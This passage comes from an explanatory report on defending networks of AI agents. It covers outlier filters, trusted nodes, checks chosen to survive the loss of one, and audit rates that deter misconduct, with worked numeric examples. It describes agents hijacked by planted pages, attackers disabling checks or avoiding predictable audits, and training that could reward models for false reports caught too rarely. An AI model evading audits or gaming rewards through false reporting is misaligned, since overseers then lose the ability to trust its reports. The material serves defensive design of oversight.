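The agents in this experiment could agree on any number because none was correct, but a report needs the right number. Suppose four agents read the planted page and report 420,000, while the fifth reads the official table and reports 240,000. With B set to 1, the filter discards the only correct value and one copy of the false one. All five agents can then agree on 420,000, even though the four that reported it are honest.

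Filters and correctors can therefore work against each other. A corrector is most useful when its answer differs from everyone else's, which is when a filter is most likely to remove it. Written claims are also harder to filter because they have no largest or smallest value to discard. Anand and Pappas leave agreement on plans and answers to future work. So far, the evidence supports filtering numerical estimates from agents with separate sources, but there is little evidence on filtering the written findings that research agents usually exchange.

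### What a trusted agent adds

An operator can exempt a corrector from the filter by telling the other agents to trust it. Trusted agents also reduce the number of links a network needs. *Resilient Consensus Protocol in the Presence of Trusted Nodes* (Abbas, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2014) proposes a method that guarantees agreement among honest agents despite any number of attacks, even in sparse networks.

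This is possible when the trusted agents form a connected dominating set, meaning that every agent outside the set reads at least one trusted agent, and the trusted agents can all reach one another through trusted agents alone. In a star, a trusted hub is enough, because every honest leaf can follow it no matter how many other leaves lie. In a ring of ten agents with two-way links, the operator would have to trust eight.

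Abbas, Laszka and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Improving Network Connectivity and Robustness Using Trusted Nodes*, applied the same idea to make a network more robust without adding links. The benefit depends on the strong assumption that trusted nodes stay intact at all times and can't fail, which is how Abbas, Laszka and colleagues define them in a related paper, *Improving Network Connectivity Using Trusted Nodes and Edges*. No operator can guarantee this for a language model that reads outside documents.

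If an attacker compromises the trusted hub of a star, every leaf accepts its false values without filtering them. The leaves may be worse off than if they had never trusted the hub. Suppose each trusted agent has a 2% chance of being compromised. If the network depends on three such agents and fails when any one of them is compromised, the chance of failure is 5.9%. If every agent instead reads all three and follows the majority, the chance is about 0.1%, provided the three fail independently, but three copies of the same model with the same sources might all fail together.

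In the experiments with human players in *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks* (2018), revealing that some players were definitely cooperative had almost no effect on how often groups agreed. It helped only when there were five adversaries and players could also send messages. Under those conditions, groups with at least two of these trusted players did significantly better than groups with none, probably because trusted players need a way to tell the others what to do. Trusted agents in a network of language models should therefore be able to send reasons and sources, and the other agents should have instructions for using them.

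### Choosing checks that can survive a loss

Operators can also plan for the failure of a check. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and the operator can afford two of these checks:

| Check | Errors it catches |
|---|---|
| A | 1 to 60 |
| B | 1 to 50 |
| C | 61 to 80 |

Checks A and C together catch 80 errors, while A and B catch 60. If an attacker disables A, however, C alone catches 20 and B alone catches 50. B's overlap with A protects the system when A fails, even though B looks redundant by the usual measure because A already catches every error B does.

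Liu and Williams (2022), in *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Action Selection in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a general version of this problem for systems such as teams of robots. An attacker sees the team's choice and removes the contribution that hurts it most, so the team tries to maximise the lowest value that could remain. Applied to checks, this means choosing

the set S with the largest value of min_i h_i(S),

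where h_i(S) is the number of errors the set still catches after the loss of check i.

This worst-case value can have rising returns. Either check alone is worth nothing, because the attacker removes it, but A and B together are worth 50. A greedy method adds one check at a time, so it has no useful first step. Liu and Williams therefore set a target and cap the value left after each possible loss at that target. The average of these capped values has diminishing returns, so a greedy method works on it. The algorithm then searches for the highest target it can meet. They tested it only in simulations. An operator choosing three checks from twelve doesn't need it, because the 220 possible combinations can be compared directly.

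### Audits as a game

An audit can prevent misconduct as well as find it, if whoever controls an agent expects to lose something when caught. Suppose misconduct gains G if it goes undetected and costs P if it is caught, and that the chance of detection is d. The expected gain is (1 − d) × G − d × P, which is no longer positive when

d ≥ G / (G + P).

If the penalty is three times the gain, the chance of detection must be at least 25% to deter an agent. If the penalty is nine times the gain, 10% is enough. Detection requires both an audit and an auditor who notices the problem. If auditors notice 80% of problems, reaching 25% means auditing 31% of the work. If they notice only 39%, as in the coding study described under "Deciding what people should review", it means auditing 64%. When the penalty only equals the gain, the threshold rises to 50%, so auditors who notice 39% of problems would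 not deter anyone even if they checked everything.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, analysed this problem for people who claim benefits or credit. In their example, half the claimants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, an audit costs the agency 1, and a false claim of 2 brings a penalty of 4 if audited. Compared with claiming honestly, a liar gains 1 if undetected and loses 3 if caught, so everyone entitled to 1 lies when the audit rate is below a threshold of 25%, and nobody lies when it is above. The agency's payoff rises from 0 to 0.25 as the audit rate approaches the threshold, jumps to almost 1.9 just above it, and then falls because further audits cost money and deter nobody else.

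A limited audit budget can have two stable outcomes, one where everyone is honest and one where everyone lies. Suppose an agency can audit 20 of 100 claimants, and lying pays only if the agency audits fewer than 25% of claims for the higher amount. If everyone is honest, only 50 people claim the higher amount, the agency can audit 40% of them, and lying doesn't pay. If everyone lies, all 100 claim it, the audit rate falls to 20%, and lying pays. Das and colleagues show that the agency can rule out the second outcome only if it can afford more than 25 audits. Once everyone was honest, it would need only 13 to keep the rate above 25%.

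The same reasoning explains why audits should usually be unpredictable but not always spread evenly. Suppose agents supplied by outside companies send 100 messages, the operator can audit 10, and the threshold is 25%. Each company knows the audit policy, and an audit always detects a false message.

| Audit policy | Chance of an audit | Messages kept honest by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten messages every time | 100% for ten, 0% for the rest | 10 |
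| Ten chosen at random from all 100 | 10% | 0 |
| Ten chosen at random from the 39 most important | 26% | 39 |

A fixed audit schedule protects only the messages on it. Random audits spread over all the messages find some false ones but are too infrequent to deter anyone. Concentrating random audits on the most important messages deters misconduct in nearly four times as many messages as the fixed schedule does, but leaves the other 61 unprotected.

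Changing the audit rate in response to incoming claims may not help. Das and colleagues compared audit rates set in advance with rates that depend on how many people make each type of claim. When each audit has a cost but there is no fixed limit on the number of audits, the rates that depend on claims have no advantage. The proof assumes that one claimant can't noticeably change the overall pattern of claims and that penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments. In a system of five agents, each agent does change the pattern, so the result may not apply.

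### What penalties can't change

An audit also has to distinguish misconduct from honest work. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, studied organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data, where a participant can raise its score without improving the model. In their analysis, a penalty deters such gaming only if it is at least

the extra gain from gaming / (how often audits flag gaming − how often they flag honest work).

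If gaming gains an agent 1 unit more than honest work, and audits flag gaming 30% of the time and honest work 10% of the time, the penalty must be at least 5 units to deter gaming. If audits flag both equally often, no penalty is large enough. A very large penalty can also discourage useful cooperation that looks suspicious.

Kim and colleagues recommend giving more weight to private or randomised tests, because participants can prepare for a public benchmark. This leaves less room for gaming only if improving the model is the sole way to do better on the private tests. They also propose a greedy method for dividing an audit budget, with the same 63% guarantee as for correctors. They assume that audits have diminishing returns, but deterrence often doesn't. In the table of audit policies, random audits across all 100 messages deter nobody until the budget exceeds 25, and then deter everyone.

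All of these results concern people or organisations with something to lose. A hijacked agent has no money or reputation, and the person behind it may lose only an account that is easy to replace. If that person gains 100 from success and loses 1 when caught, deterrence requires a detection rate just over 99%. Penalties also don't stop a model from repeating a false claim it picked up from its sources or training, because the model isn't weighing a gain against a risk. The operator has to correct the source or replace the model.

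Penalties can still influence the company that supplies an agent, for example through a contract that withholds payment after a failed audit. They might also influence a model during training. If the reward is 1 for an undetected false report and −3 for a detected one, false reports earn a positive reward on average whenever checks catch fewer than 25% of them. Training could then reinforce false reporting. Neither Das and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested language models, so it is unclear how closely a trained model would follow this threshold.

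When an opponent can't be deterred, an audit helps only by finding harm in time to stop it. Unpredictable audits are still useful, because even an opponent who doesn't mind getting caught can avoid a check that always happens in the same place.
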